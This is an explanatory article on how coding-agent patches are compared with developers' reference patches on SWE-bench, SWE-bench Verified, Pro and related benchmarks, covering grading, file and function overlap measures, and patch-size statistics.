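# Comparing coding-agent patches with reference patches on SWE-bench-style benchmarks

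## The tasks, the two patches and the tests that decide

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that write software. Each task gives the system a real problem from an open-source project, along with the project's code from before the problem was fixed. The system is usually a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands on its own. It has to change the code to fix the problem, and a set of tests then determines whether it succeeded. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) introduced this format, and later benchmarks have borrowed most of it.

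Every task also comes with a reference patch, the change the project's own developers made to fix the problem. Many papers call it the gold, oracle or developer patch. The agent isn't given this patch, and the change it submits is called the agent patch. Researchers can compare the two to see whether the agent edited the same files, whether it changed more lines, and whether the two patched programs behave alike.

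### From a pull request to a task

Projects on the code-hosting site GitHub track bugs and feature requests as *issues*. To resolve an issue, a developer opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that the maintainers review and, if satisfied, merge into the project. Careful developers include new tests in the same pull request to catch the bug if it returns, and SWE-bench depends on these tests.

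Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that touched at least one test file, which left 11,407 candidates. They then split each pull request by file path. Changes to files with a word like "test" or "testing" in the path became the *test patch*, and everything else became the reference patch. Under this crude rule, a reference patch contains no edits to test files, even though its author nearly always wrote some, but it may well include documentation.

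Next, the researchers set each candidate's repository back to its *base commit* (the saved version the developer started from), added the test patch and ran the tests. They then added the reference patch and ran the same tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed candidates whose first run stopped with errors suggesting that the tests relied on a name introduced by the fix, since nobody could be expected to guess that name. This left 2,294 tasks.

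The trial run also produces the lists for grading. FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the reference patch and passed after it, so they check the fix. PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both times, so they check that nothing else broke. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. A test that the reference patch broke is on neither list, so an agent isn't penalized for breaking it. Because both lists are based on the reference patch's results, that patch gets full marks by construction.

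The agent receives the repository at the base commit and a problem statement, which is essentially the title and body of the issue. Jimenez and colleagues also describe adding comments posted before the pull request's first commit, but OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) states that the agent sees only the main issue text. The agent sees neither the tests nor the pull request discussion, where developers sometimes settle details missing from the issue.

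### Grading, step by step

The grading program (the *harness*) treats every agent patch the same way. In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues published, it works through seven steps:

1. Discard any file changes and return the repository to the base commit.
2. Switch on the software environment for that version of the project.
3. Install the project.
4. Apply the test patch.
5. Apply the agent patch.
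6. If the agent patch doesn't apply cleanly, try to repair its formatting and apply it again.
7. Run the tests and record the result of each one.

If the patch still won't apply or the tests won't run, the score is zero. Newer versions of the harness run these steps in Docker containers, sealed software environments that behave the same on every machine.

In step 7, the test command names only the files that appear in the test patch. If a project has three hundred test files and the original pull request touched one of them, the harness runs only that one. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, treat this as a flaw, since a patch can break something that a neighbouring test file would have caught. The harness also resets the test files, as Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) point out in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, so tests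 that the agent writes or edits do not affect the verdict.

A task is *resolved* if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the issue but breaks one old test scores the same as a patch that does nothing. The *resolve rate* is the share of attempted tasks that an agent resolves. In 2023, the best model in the original paper's main comparison resolved 1.96% of the full benchmark. The 18 models that Goel and colleagues studied in 2026 resolved between 64.0% and 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified, an easier subset.

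A "resolved" patch is one that passed these particular tests, and some such patches are wrong. Wang and colleagues call passing patches "plausible", a term from older research on automatic program repair that is perhaps more accurate than "resolved".

### What a patch looks like

Both patches are stretches of text in a format called a *diff*, which lists only what changed. Take an invented online-shop program that crashes when its settings file is empty. The cause is that a function named `parse` returns nothing at all (Python's `None`) for empty text, and two other functions then try to use the result. The developers might have fixed it like this:

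```diff
diff --git a/shop/config.py b/shop/config.py
--- a/shop/config.py
+++ b/shop/config.py
@@ -11,7 +11,7 @@ def load_config(path):
     """Read the settings from a file."""
     with open(path) as handle:
         text = handle.read()
-    settings = parse(text)
+    settings = parse(text) or {}
     settings.setdefault("currency", "EUR")
     settings["source"] = path
     return settings
@@ -31,6 +31,8 @@ def reload_config(path, old):
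     """Read the file again and update the old settings."""
     with open(path) as handle:
         text = handle.read()
+    if not text.strip():
+        return old
     new = parse(text)
     old.update(new)
     return old
```

The top three lines name the *file*. Each line that begins with `@@` opens a *hunk*, a contiguous block of changed lines and some of the lines around them. The numbers give the hunk's position and length. The first hunk starts at line 11 and covers seven lines both before and after the change, while the second starts at line 31 and grows from six lines to eight. The name of the enclosing function follows the numbers. A minus sign marks a *removed line* and a plus sign an *added line*. The unmarked lines are unchanged context that helps the patching program find the right place.

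This patch changes two functions in one file, in two hunks, with three added lines and one removed. That makes four changed lines, because a line edited in place counts as both a removal and an addition. A person would probably say that the developer edited one line and wrote two new ones.

Definitions like this can change a figure a lot. The reference patches in SWE-bench average 32.8 changed lines (22.3 added and 10.5 removed). Jimenez and colleagues also give an average total length of 74.5 lines for the same patches, presumably because that figure includes context lines. Anyone comparing patch sizes across papers needs to check what each paper counted.

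### Four benchmarks

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, all in Python. Most of the research on agent patches uses a smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 with the help of the original authors. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks for vague issues and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them gave it a severe label. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the rest. They are mostly bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

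**SWE-bench Pro** is an attempt at something harder. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, covering new features as well as bugs. They worked from pairs of consecutive commits rather than from pull requests. Human writers then filled out each task description with a list of requirements and, where the tests expect a particular function or class name, with that name. Only 731 of the tasks are public. Another 858 are in reserve, and 276 come from the private code of start-up companies. (OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for both sets: OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended Pro in place of Verified, and OpenAI later audited Pro and gave up on that as well.)

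**DeepSWE** comes from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, DeepSWE's 113 tasks span 91 repositories, and its makers wrote them from scratch instead of mining old pull requests. *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, counts 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and five each in JavaScript and Rust. The tasks ask for whole features, and a hand-written program checks each solution's observable behaviour. The makers never submitted their reference patches to the projects, so no maintainer has merged them, which gives them rather less authority than reference patches in other benchmarks. Goel and colleagues ran DeepSWE's reference patches through the task tests, and four failed.

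### How small the reference patches are

Verified's reference patches are tiny. OpenAI's annotators estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, and Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an Epoch AI report, set those estimates against the size of the patches:

| Estimated time for the fix | Share of Verified tasks | Average changed lines in the reference patch |
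|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |

Only three tasks are in the band above four hours. Weighting each band's average by its number of tasks gives an overall average of between 13 and 14 lines. Deng and colleagues count 161 of the 500 tasks that need only one or two lines changed. They deliberately left small edits out of SWE-bench Pro, where the reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

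The size of the reference patch affects any figure that has it in the denominator. Suppose an agent makes the same fix as the developers and adds a five-line check for bad input. That check makes the agent's patch twice as long as a five-line reference patch, but only about 5% longer than a typical SWE-bench Pro reference patch.

Averaging the ratios of agent to reference patch length makes the distortion from small patches worse. If two tasks have reference patches of 2 and 100 lines, and an agent writes ten more lines than the developers on each, the ratios are 6 and 1.1. Their average is 3.55, which could be reported as the agent writing three and a half times as much code as people do. Dividing the total lines instead gives 122 to 102, or about 1.2. Both calculations are correct, but the average of ratios mostly reflects the smallest tasks. Medians are less sensitive to this, but they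 help little when most of a benchmark's reference patches are small.

Measures of where a patch edits the code have the same problem. The median SWE-bench reference patch edits a single function. For such a task, the share of developer-edited functions that the agent also edited can only be 0% or 100%, so a near miss scores 0%.

The benchmark separates each pull request's test edits from its reference patch. If an agent writes a regression test, as a good developer would, the added lines count towards its side of the ratio but have no counterpart in the reference patch. Unless the comparison excludes those lines, the agent will look wordy partly because of how the pull request was split.

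### One accepted answer

In the shop program example, an agent given the same issue might leave `config.py` alone and add two lines to the file that defines `parse`, so that `parse` returns an empty dictionary for empty text. This would stop both crashes, and the task tests would very likely pass. But the agent patch shares no file, function or line with the reference patch, so it is a complete miss by every measure of location. It is also half the size of the reference patch.

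The agent's patch might be better than the reference patch, since it repairs the cause once instead of patching two symptoms. But it also changes what every other caller of `parse` receives. If one of them relied on getting `None`, the patch introduces a bug in code that the tests may never reach. Someone would have to look at those other callers to judge which fix is better, and measuring the distance between the two patches doesn't help.

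Jimenez and colleagues expected agent patches to differ from the reference patches, and listed the freedom to depart from the developers' solution among the benchmark's advantages. They also noticed that many reference patches do more than the issue asks, such as tidying the surrounding code or preventing future problems, so an agent that changes less than the developers did may have missed something or may have kept to the request. The maintainers merged one patch and had no reason to say which others they would have accepted. When an agent patch resolves the task but differs from the reference patch, how can anyone tell whether the difference is harmless or a fault?

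## Where agents edit: files, functions and fault location

Location is the easiest difference to measure. A short program can list the files and functions that each patch changes and compare the lists, without anyone running or reading the code. Some researchers do this to see how closely an agent's finished patch follows the developers' patch. Others study *fault localization*, the task of finding the files, functions or lines where a fix belongs, and treat the locations in the reference patch as the correct answer. This assumes that each bug has one right place to fix it, but many bugs can be fixed in several places.

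### Overlap precision and recall

Let A be the set of places that the agent patch changes, and R the set of places that the reference patch changes. The places can be files, functions or lines, as long as both sets use the same kind. Then:

- precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|
- recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here |A ∩ R| is the number of places both patches change. Precision drops when the agent edits places the developers left alone, and recall drops when it skips places they edited. F1 stays close to the lower of these scores and reaches 1 only when the two sets are identical. Some papers instead use the *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of places both patches change by the number either changes.

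Suppose an agent working on the invented shop program makes exactly the developers' fix in `shop/config.py` but leaves behind `reproduce.py`, a small script it wrote beforehand to trigger the crash. The agent patch includes every new file in the repository, so A contains `shop/config.py` and `reproduce.py`, while R contains only `shop/config.py`. File precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3. An agent that fixed `shop/config.py` and then damaged the payment code in a second file would get the same three scores.

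The function-level score depends on how the agent wrote the script. If the commands are outside any function, the agent has edited only the two functions that the developers edited, and precision stays at 1. If the agent put them in a function called `main`, that counts as a third edited function, and precision falls to 2/3.

Comparing edited lines takes more care than comparing files or functions, because an added line has no position in the old file. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, records each added line relative to a fixed point in the existing code. Its *line recall* counts a match if the agent added or deleted something at the same spot as the reference patch, whatever the text. Its *edit recall* also requires the same text. If the agent had written `parse(text) or dict()` where the developers wrote `parse(text) or {}`, line recall for that hunk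 would be 1 and edit recall 1/2, although the two expressions do the same thing.

The overlap between agent and reference patches shrinks quickly from files to changed lines. *AgenticRepair* (2026) compares 298 patches submitted by a system that repairs security flaws with the reference patches. None was identical to its reference. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.58 for files but about 0.06 for the text of the changed lines.

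(Some comparisons only look as if they measure overlap. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compare how many files, functions and lines the two patches change. An agent patch can match the reference patch on all three counts without sharing a single file with it.)

### Exact matches among the agents of 2024

*Evaluating Software Development Agents* (Chen and Jiang, 2024) was the first large comparison of this kind and is now mostly of historical interest. It covers 4,892 patches from the ten agents at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in August 2024. It reports how often F1 was exactly 1, meaning that the agent edited the same set of files, or of functions, as the developers. The last column below gives the net number of new files across all the patches that applied cleanly, whether or not they resolved the issue.

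| Agent | Tasks resolved | Same files | Same functions | New files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gru | 226 | 87% | 24% | 0 |
| HoneyComb | 203 | 55% | 15% | 0 |
| Amazon Q (July version) | 194 | 84% | 6% | 0 |
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o | 192 | 89% | 26% | 0 |
| Factory Code Droid | 185 | 95% | 24% | 0 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 168 | 15% | 13% | 640 |
| AppMap Navie, GPT-4o | 131 | 82% | 22% | 0 |
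| Amazon Q (April version) | 128 | 90% | 14% | 1 |
| EPAM AI/Run, GPT-4o | 120 | 65% | 22% | 6 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 116 | 60% | 25% | 578 |

SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands out with an exact-match rate of 15%. Its 459 applied patches changed 574 existing files and created 640 new ones, while the developers created one new file across all 500 tasks. A patch with even one extra file can't be an exact match, however good the fix is. Chen and Jiang don't say what the new files were, but scripts like `reproduce.py` are likely. The 15% is therefore probably due more to leftover files than to edits in the wrong place.

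New files explain only part of the mismatch with the developers' files. SWE-agent with GPT-4o created nearly as many per patch (1.3 against 1.4) but still matched the developers' files on 60% of its resolved tasks. Perhaps it left scripts behind in fewer runs but left more each time. HoneyComb created no new files on balance, yet matched the developers' files on only 55% of its resolved tasks. Its patches changed about 1.5 existing files each, against 1.2 for the reference patches, so it must have edited project files that the developers did not.

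The function column is harder to interpret. Between 6% and 26% of resolved patches changed exactly the developers' functions, but this doesn't necessarily mean that agents and developers disagreed about where the bugs were. Chen and Jiang don't explain how they counted edits outside any function, such as a changed import or a new constant at the top of a file. If a reference patch contains only such edits, R is empty and recall is zero divided by zero. If the scoring program treats that as "no match", no agent can match the reference on that task. An agent can also miss an exact match by editing the right function and moving two of its lines into a new helper, because it has then changed two functions where the developers changed one.

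Unresolved patches matched the reference patches less often. Between 6% and 55% edited the same files, and between 1% and 10% edited the same functions. Agents may have failed partly because they edited the wrong places, but the tasks also differed. The reference patches touched 1.09 files on average for the 330 tasks that at least one agent resolved, and 1.53 for the 170 that none did. An exact match is harder to get when there are more files to match.

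Chen and Jiang warn that an agent patch may break something the task tests never exercise if it edits different functions from the developers' patch, because the developers wrote those tests to check their own change. This seems right. Their converse claim, that the tests cover a patch well if it edits the same functions, is weaker because two patches can change the same function in quite different ways.

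### Fewer files than the developers

An agent can also miss an exact match with the reference patch by editing fewer files. In SWE-bench Verified, 71 of the 500 reference patches edit more than one file. Ganhotra's *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* examines how the ten leading systems of late 2024 handled those tasks. Together, the systems resolved 29 of them, and for 20 of the 29, at least one system's successful patch edited only one file.

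Ganhotra published the names of the files that each system edited in those 20 tasks. In 17 of them, every system that resolved the task left at least one reference file untouched. In three of those 17, all ten systems resolved the task and all ten skipped the same reference file. The tests for these three tasks evidently pass without the developers' changes to that file, and there are three possible explanations for this.

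An agent's patch may pass the tests and still be incomplete. In one task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the developers edited `text.py` and the code for two drawing backends, Agg and Cairo. The names of the leftover test scripts suggest that the task was about smoothing the edges of text. All five systems passed, but only one edited all three files. Two edited `text.py` and the Agg code, and two edited only `text.py`. If the Cairo code needed its own change, four of the five patches don't fix the problem for Cairo users.

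An agent that edits different files from the developers may have found a different fix. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the developers edited `sklearn/base.py` and a file for feature selection. Four systems resolved the task, all by editing a third file, `sklearn/utils/_set_output.py`, so their file precision and recall are both zero. All four are unlikely to have passed by luck with edits to the same unrelated file, so the bug could presumably be fixed there too.

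The extra files in the reference patch may also be incidental. Another scikit-learn reference patch edits `dict_learning.py` and an example script for plotting the results. Four systems resolved the task without touching the example, which hardly seems a failure to find the bug. Refactoring can also add edits that the fix doesn't need. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the code checker Pylint ignored the user's list of files to skip when it searched folders recursively. The agent OpenHands fixed the function that does the search. The developers noticed that a second function contained the same logic and moved it into a shared helper. OpenHands got the behaviour right, though its version spends time searching folders it could have skipped.

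Ganhotra suspects that many of the one-file patches would need significant changes before a maintainer accepted them, but allows that some may be better than the developers' version and that only an expert reviewer could tell. Leftover files can also badly distort file-level scores. In one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the OpenHands patch contains 31 files: one reference file, one other source file, and 29 files left over from a trial run that built web pages. The patch resolved the task, but its file precision is 1/31, or about 3%.

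### Finding the file and still failing

Majgaonkar and colleagues use a more forgiving rule, under which the leftover scripts don't prevent a match. They count a file match if the agent patch includes every file in the reference patch (a recall of 1), and ignore anything extra. They do the same for functions and hunks, and give partial credit when every hunk is present but some line numbers are off by up to five.

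They applied this to three agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. Lite is an older subset of 300 tasks whose reference patches each edit a single file. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results among the three agents.

| What the agent patch covers | Lite, resolved | Lite, unresolved | Verified, resolved | Verified, unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
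| All reference files | 94–97% | 73–81% | 92–96% | 59–67% |
| All reference functions | 21–34% | 18–27% | 28–32% | 14–16% |
| All reference hunks, exactly | 3–6% | 1–2% | 5–8% | 0–1% |
| All reference hunks, within five lines | 9–12% | 4–10% | 10–13% | 2–5% |

Majgaonkar and colleagues state in their abstract that agents find the problematic files in 72–81% of cases even when they fail to solve the task. That range comes from SWE-bench Lite alone, and on SWE-bench Verified it is 59–67%. They find the drop surprising because human reviewers had screened Verified for clarity, and they suggest that clearer tasks may expose weaknesses that noisier ones hide.

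OpenHands missed a reference file in 20% of its failures on Lite and 37% on Verified, but multi-file tasks could account for that whole 17-point gap without the agent being any worse at finding bugs. Lite has no tasks with several reference files, while Verified has 71, and agents fail most of those. According to Ganhotra's figures, OpenHands resolved 18 of the 71 and 265 of all 500 Verified tasks. So in 53 of its 235 unresolved tasks, or 23%, it had to edit two or more files to count as a match.

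Although the paper is about *trajectories*, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, these figures come from the final patches, so an agent that opened the right file, studied the right function and then edited something else would count as a miss. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the steps in 16,758 runs by seven models. For each run, they listed the files the agent opened, the functions it saw and the functions it edited, and calculated each list's precision and recall against the reference patch. They then sorted the failed runs by the first stage at which recall fell below one half.

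For the model GPT-5 working through SWE-agent on Verified, the 163 failed runs split like this:

- In 7%, the agent didn't open enough of the reference files.
- In 4%, it opened the files but didn't look at the reference functions.
- In 21%, it saw the functions but edited something else.
- In 68%, it edited the reference functions and still failed.

Across the five stronger models, running in either SWE-agent or OpenHands, 61–69% of failures came at the last stage, after the agent had found the right place for the fix. Kim and colleagues conclude that these models fail mostly at writing the fix. The conclusion holds less well on PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, where only 31% of GPT-5's failures in SWE-agent reached that stage. In 60% of them, the agent never opened the right files or never looked at the right functions.

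The two studies seem to contradict each other about functions. On Verified, Majgaonkar and colleagues find that about 15% of failed patches cover the reference functions, while Kim and colleagues classify more than 60% of failures as having edited them. The first study requires a patch to cover all of the reference functions and the second requires half, but these thresholds are the same when the reference patch changes only one function, as it often does.

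A likelier cause is when each team measured the edits. Kim and colleagues add up edits over the whole run, so they seem to give credit for functions that the agent edited and later restored. In 266 of the 914 failures they examined from their last group, the agent had tried at least three edits to a reference file and none had survived in the final patch. They also labelled 161 of the 914 "Wrong Function in File", although failures in this group are supposed to have edited the right functions. In five cases, the agent had at some point produced a patch identical to the reference patch, then made further changes that broke it. Kim and colleagues submitted those five intermediate patches for grading, and all five passed.

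Majgaonkar and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the resolved patches on Verified cover the developers' functions. Newer agents may be better at this, but the figure is hard to reconcile with Goel and colleagues' finding that only 2,607 of 14,591 pieces of agent code lay outside the functions that the developers had touched. Part of the discrepancy may come from how edits are matched to functions. One shortcut is to take the function name from the line that opens each hunk, but if the edit is in the first few lines of a function, that line usually names the function above it. Two patches that edit the same function can then appear to edit different ones. Neither Majgaonkar and colleagues nor Chen and Jiang describe how they identified functions, so their function-level figures deserve less trust than their file-level ones.

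### What agents read before they edit

To fix a function, an agent usually has to read a good deal of code that it won't change. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents find that code. Both use the same precision and recall formulas, but the target is the code an agent needs to read, so the scores don't directly measure whether it edited the right lines.

*ContextBench* (2026) contains 1,136 tasks from 66 projects in eight programming languages, drawn from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks. The selection favours hard tasks with scattered edits. For each task, experienced developers started from the reference patch and traced the other code needed to write the fix, which they called the *gold context*. To check that it was sufficient, they gave it to GPT-5 without the rest of the project and let the model try five times. If any attempt passed the tests, a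 second developer trimmed whatever looked redundant. If none did, two more developers annotated the task independently, and the three agreed on a version.

The average gold context covers 4 files, 20 functions or classes (the paper calls them blocks) and 460 lines, far more than a typical reference patch. Before submitting a patch, the agent has to list the code it considers essential, and the benchmark scores that list. These are the results for four models on a 500-task subset, all using the same simple agent, mini-SWE-agent:

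| Model | Files: recall / precision | Blocks: recall / precision | Lines: recall / precision | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.30 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.37 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.63 | 0.31 / 0.53 | 36% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.49 | 40% |

The paper's table does not support its conclusion that language models consistently favour recall over precision. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 do list too much code at the block and line levels, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 have higher precision than recall at every level. The two models with higher line recall resolved more tasks, though four models are too few to establish a relationship.

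More elaborate agents didn't clearly do better. Five agents, all using GPT-5, had file recall between 0.61 and 0.73 and line recall between 0.46 and 0.61. The simple mini-SWE-agent had the highest line recall. It resolved 47% of the tasks, while Prometheus, which builds a map of how the parts of the project relate, resolved 51%.

*ContextBench* also compares the code each agent opened with the code it listed at the end. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out just under 20% of the gold context they had seen, and the other two models left out more than 40%. The paper treats this as a sign that agents find useful code and then fail to use it. The agents write the final list themselves, so the omissions could also mean that they are bad at reporting what they used.

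*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its target on the code that successful runs read. The researchers took 848 tasks in ten languages, each with at least two successful runs by strong models, and found the lines that all of a task's successful runs had read. A language model then added some code that only certain runs had read but that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. An agent under test returns the five stretches of code it considers most relevant, in order, and doesn't have to fix anything.

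Five general-purpose agents, including Claude Code and Codex, scored almost alike when run with GPT-5.4. They hit 64–68% of the target files but covered only 14–19% of the target lines. The average target is 1,578 lines long, in fewer than five stretches, because agents tend to read files in big chunks. An agent that picks out the 50 lines that explain the bug will get a very low recall score if earlier runs happened to open 400 lines around them. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* therefore goes too far in describing the target lines as the ones "that actually matter".

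A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. On 150 tasks, they hid the whole project except for the lines each agent had selected, and had one fixed agent write a patch from those lines alone. This agent resolved 59.7% of the tasks with the complete target visible, 48.0% with Claude Code's selection, and 4.7% with randomly chosen code. Claude Code's selections covered only about 15% of the target lines on the full benchmark but led to four-fifths as many successes as the complete target, so most of the missing lines can't have mattered much.

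CoSIL, a research system that follows the calls between functions, covered 79% of the target lines, and its selections led to a resolve rate of 59.3%, practically the same as with the complete target. When Zhang and colleagues removed whole stretches of target code, the resolve rate on easier tasks stayed low until between half and three-quarters of the stretches were visible. Losing an entire relevant function seems to do more harm than losing the lines around one.

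### One bug, several places to fix it

A programmer could fix the shop program's crash in the two functions that call `parse` (the *callers*) or in `parse` itself (the *callee*). A bug in the mathematics library SymPy could also be fixed in more than one place. Dividing certain polynomials returned a wrong answer because the program simplified the numbers too far. The developers corrected a utility function that converts fractions into polynomials. SWE-agent instead changed the division code to compare the simplified value with the original and keep the original if they differ. Majgaonkar and colleagues think the agent's patch shows less mathematical knowledge. It also counts as a miss when measured by function overlap, because it edits a different function, but it resolved the task, which the two other agents in their study failed to do.

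In Ganhotra's lists, nine of the ten systems passed the tests for a task from xarray, a library for labelled data tables, but they didn't all edit the same files. Five edited the same two files as the developers, `dataset.py` and `variable.py`. The other four edited only `dataarray.py`, which neither the developers nor the other five systems touched. File recall is therefore 1 for the first five and 0 for the other four.

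Some misses are failures to find the bug. *ContextBench* describes a Django task in which a validation check raised error E028 when two models used the same database table name. The check was too strict for projects with several databases, and the developers relaxed it in `model_checks.py`. Agentless picked out ten files to examine, many of them about database models, but never opened `model_checks.py`. It changed how Django works out table names instead, and failed. In another Django task, about time zones, OpenHands searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code. It fixed MySQL and never looked at the parallel code for SQLite and Oracle, even though it had reproduced the bug in SQLite.

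Legitimate fixes that edit different files from the reference patch seem fairly rare. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only 3–8% of resolved patches leave out a reference file, and some of those will be incomplete fixes. It is less clear how often legitimate fixes edit different functions. Kim and colleagues looked at 350 tasks that two or more models had resolved, and in 93.7% of them the successful patches edited exactly the same functions. They take this as evidence that the task mostly determines which functions to edit. But these are the easier tasks, where there may be only one sensible place to make the change. The comparison is also between agents, which can agree with each other and still differ from the developers, as the four systems did in the scikit-learn task.

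The code that must be read to solve a task may vary less between solutions than the code that is edited. For 82 of its tasks, *ContextBench* derived a separate gold context from each of two or three different patches that passed the tests and did the same thing. The average Jaccard similarity between these contexts was 0.95. This is roughly what one would expect, since a person fixing the caller and a person fixing the callee would both have to read both functions. However, the sample is small, and the patches may have differed only in wording.

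Failed patches that edit an unexpected file are the hardest to interpret because, unlike with a resolved patch, the tests don't show that a fix was possible there. The agent may have misunderstood the bug, or it may have chosen a good place and made a mistake in the code. A comparison with the reference patch counts both as localization failures, so such comparisons probably exaggerate how often agents look in the wrong place.

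Adding neighbouring functions to the reference set doesn't solve this. Kim and colleagues extended each set to include functions one call away from those the developers had changed. The models' ranking stayed the same, but more of the failures moved into the group that hadn't opened enough of the right files. The larger set made recall stricter, because an agent now had to visit both the callers and the callees to reach full recall, while a working fix may need only one of them.

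## How much agents change: lines, hunks and kinds of file

Two patches can edit the same function and still differ greatly in size. A longer patch takes reviewers longer to read and leaves more room for mistakes. In several published counts, agents change more than twice as many lines in total as the developers did. For recent agents, the extra lines are mostly tests, which reference patches don't include.

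### Ways of counting

Researchers measure a patch's size by its hunk count, its *total change* (added plus removed lines) and its *net change* (added minus removed lines), which is how much the code grew. The developers' patch to the invented shop program adds three lines and removes one, so its total change is 4 and its net change is 2.

To compare an agent with the developers, researchers usually divide the agent's total change by the reference patch's. They then have to combine the ratios from hundreds of tasks, and the choice of method matters even more when an agent leaves files behind. In these five invented tasks, the agent left an 80-line script behind on task B:

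| Task | Reference patch (lines) | Agent patch (lines) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 84 | 21.0 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| D | 14 | 14 | 1.0 |
| E | 70 | 38 | 0.54 |
| Sum | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |

The mean of the five ratios is 4.9, the median is 1.0, and the ratio of the sums is 1.5. If the agent had deleted its script, the mean would be 0.95 and the ratio of the sums would be 0.7, but the median would still be 1.0.

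This happens with real agents too. Chen and Jiang found that the 226 patches with which the agent Gru resolved a task changed 5.67 lines on average, 24% fewer than the 7.48 in the reference patches for the same tasks. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, found Gru's patches to be 34% longer than the reference. Their entry for Gru also resolved 226 tasks, so both teams probably measured the same patches. Chen and Jiang compared the average lengths, while Luo and colleagues averaged the ratios for individual tasks. Gru evidently changed more lines than the developers where the reference patch was tiny and fewer where it was long.

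Ratios of net change are even less reliable. If the developers only rewrote a line in place, the reference patch's net change is zero and the ratio is undefined. Luo and colleagues report net-change ratios without explaining how they handled such tasks.

### The agents of 2024

When SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved a task in 2024, its patch added an average of 5.7 lines and removed 1.3. The reference patches for those tasks added an average of 3.6 lines and removed 2.0. SWE-agent's patches averaged 1.5 hunks in 1.2 files, while the reference patches averaged 1.3 hunks in one file. Most of the difference came from code for reproducing the bug. These averages exclude the largest tenth of the values.

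Chen and Jiang did no such trimming and found much wider gaps. HoneyComb changed 47.54 lines on average where the developers changed 7.71, and SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 43.35 against 7.85. SWE-agent's extra lines are consistent with the new files it left behind, whereas HoneyComb's went into existing files. Four of the ten agents (Gru, AutoCodeRover, Factory Code Droid and the April version of Amazon Q) changed fewer lines than the developers, although the difference was not statistically significant for Code Droid.

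An agent's design seems to account for much of this spread. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, compared agents that follow a fixed sequence of steps, such as Agentless and AutoCodeRover, with agents that let the model choose each step, such as SWE-agent and OpenHands. These are the averages for 424 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, resolved or not, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model:

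| Author of the patch | Lines | Hunks | Files edited | Files added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 38.7 | 2.51 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Agentless | 22.0 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 0 |
| AutoCodeRover | 23.0 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 0 |
| SWE-agent | 101.5 | 3.62 | 2.96 | 1.60 |
| OpenHands | 474.2 | 4.97 | 5.18 | 3.97 |

(The line counts seem to include unchanged context lines, so they are comparable with each other but not with other papers' figures.)

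OpenHands wrote its longest patches for the easiest tasks, averaging 857 lines and 7.5 new files, compared with 260 lines and 1.5 new files for the hard ones. Easy bugs don't need more code than hard ones, so most of this code is presumably left over from trial runs.

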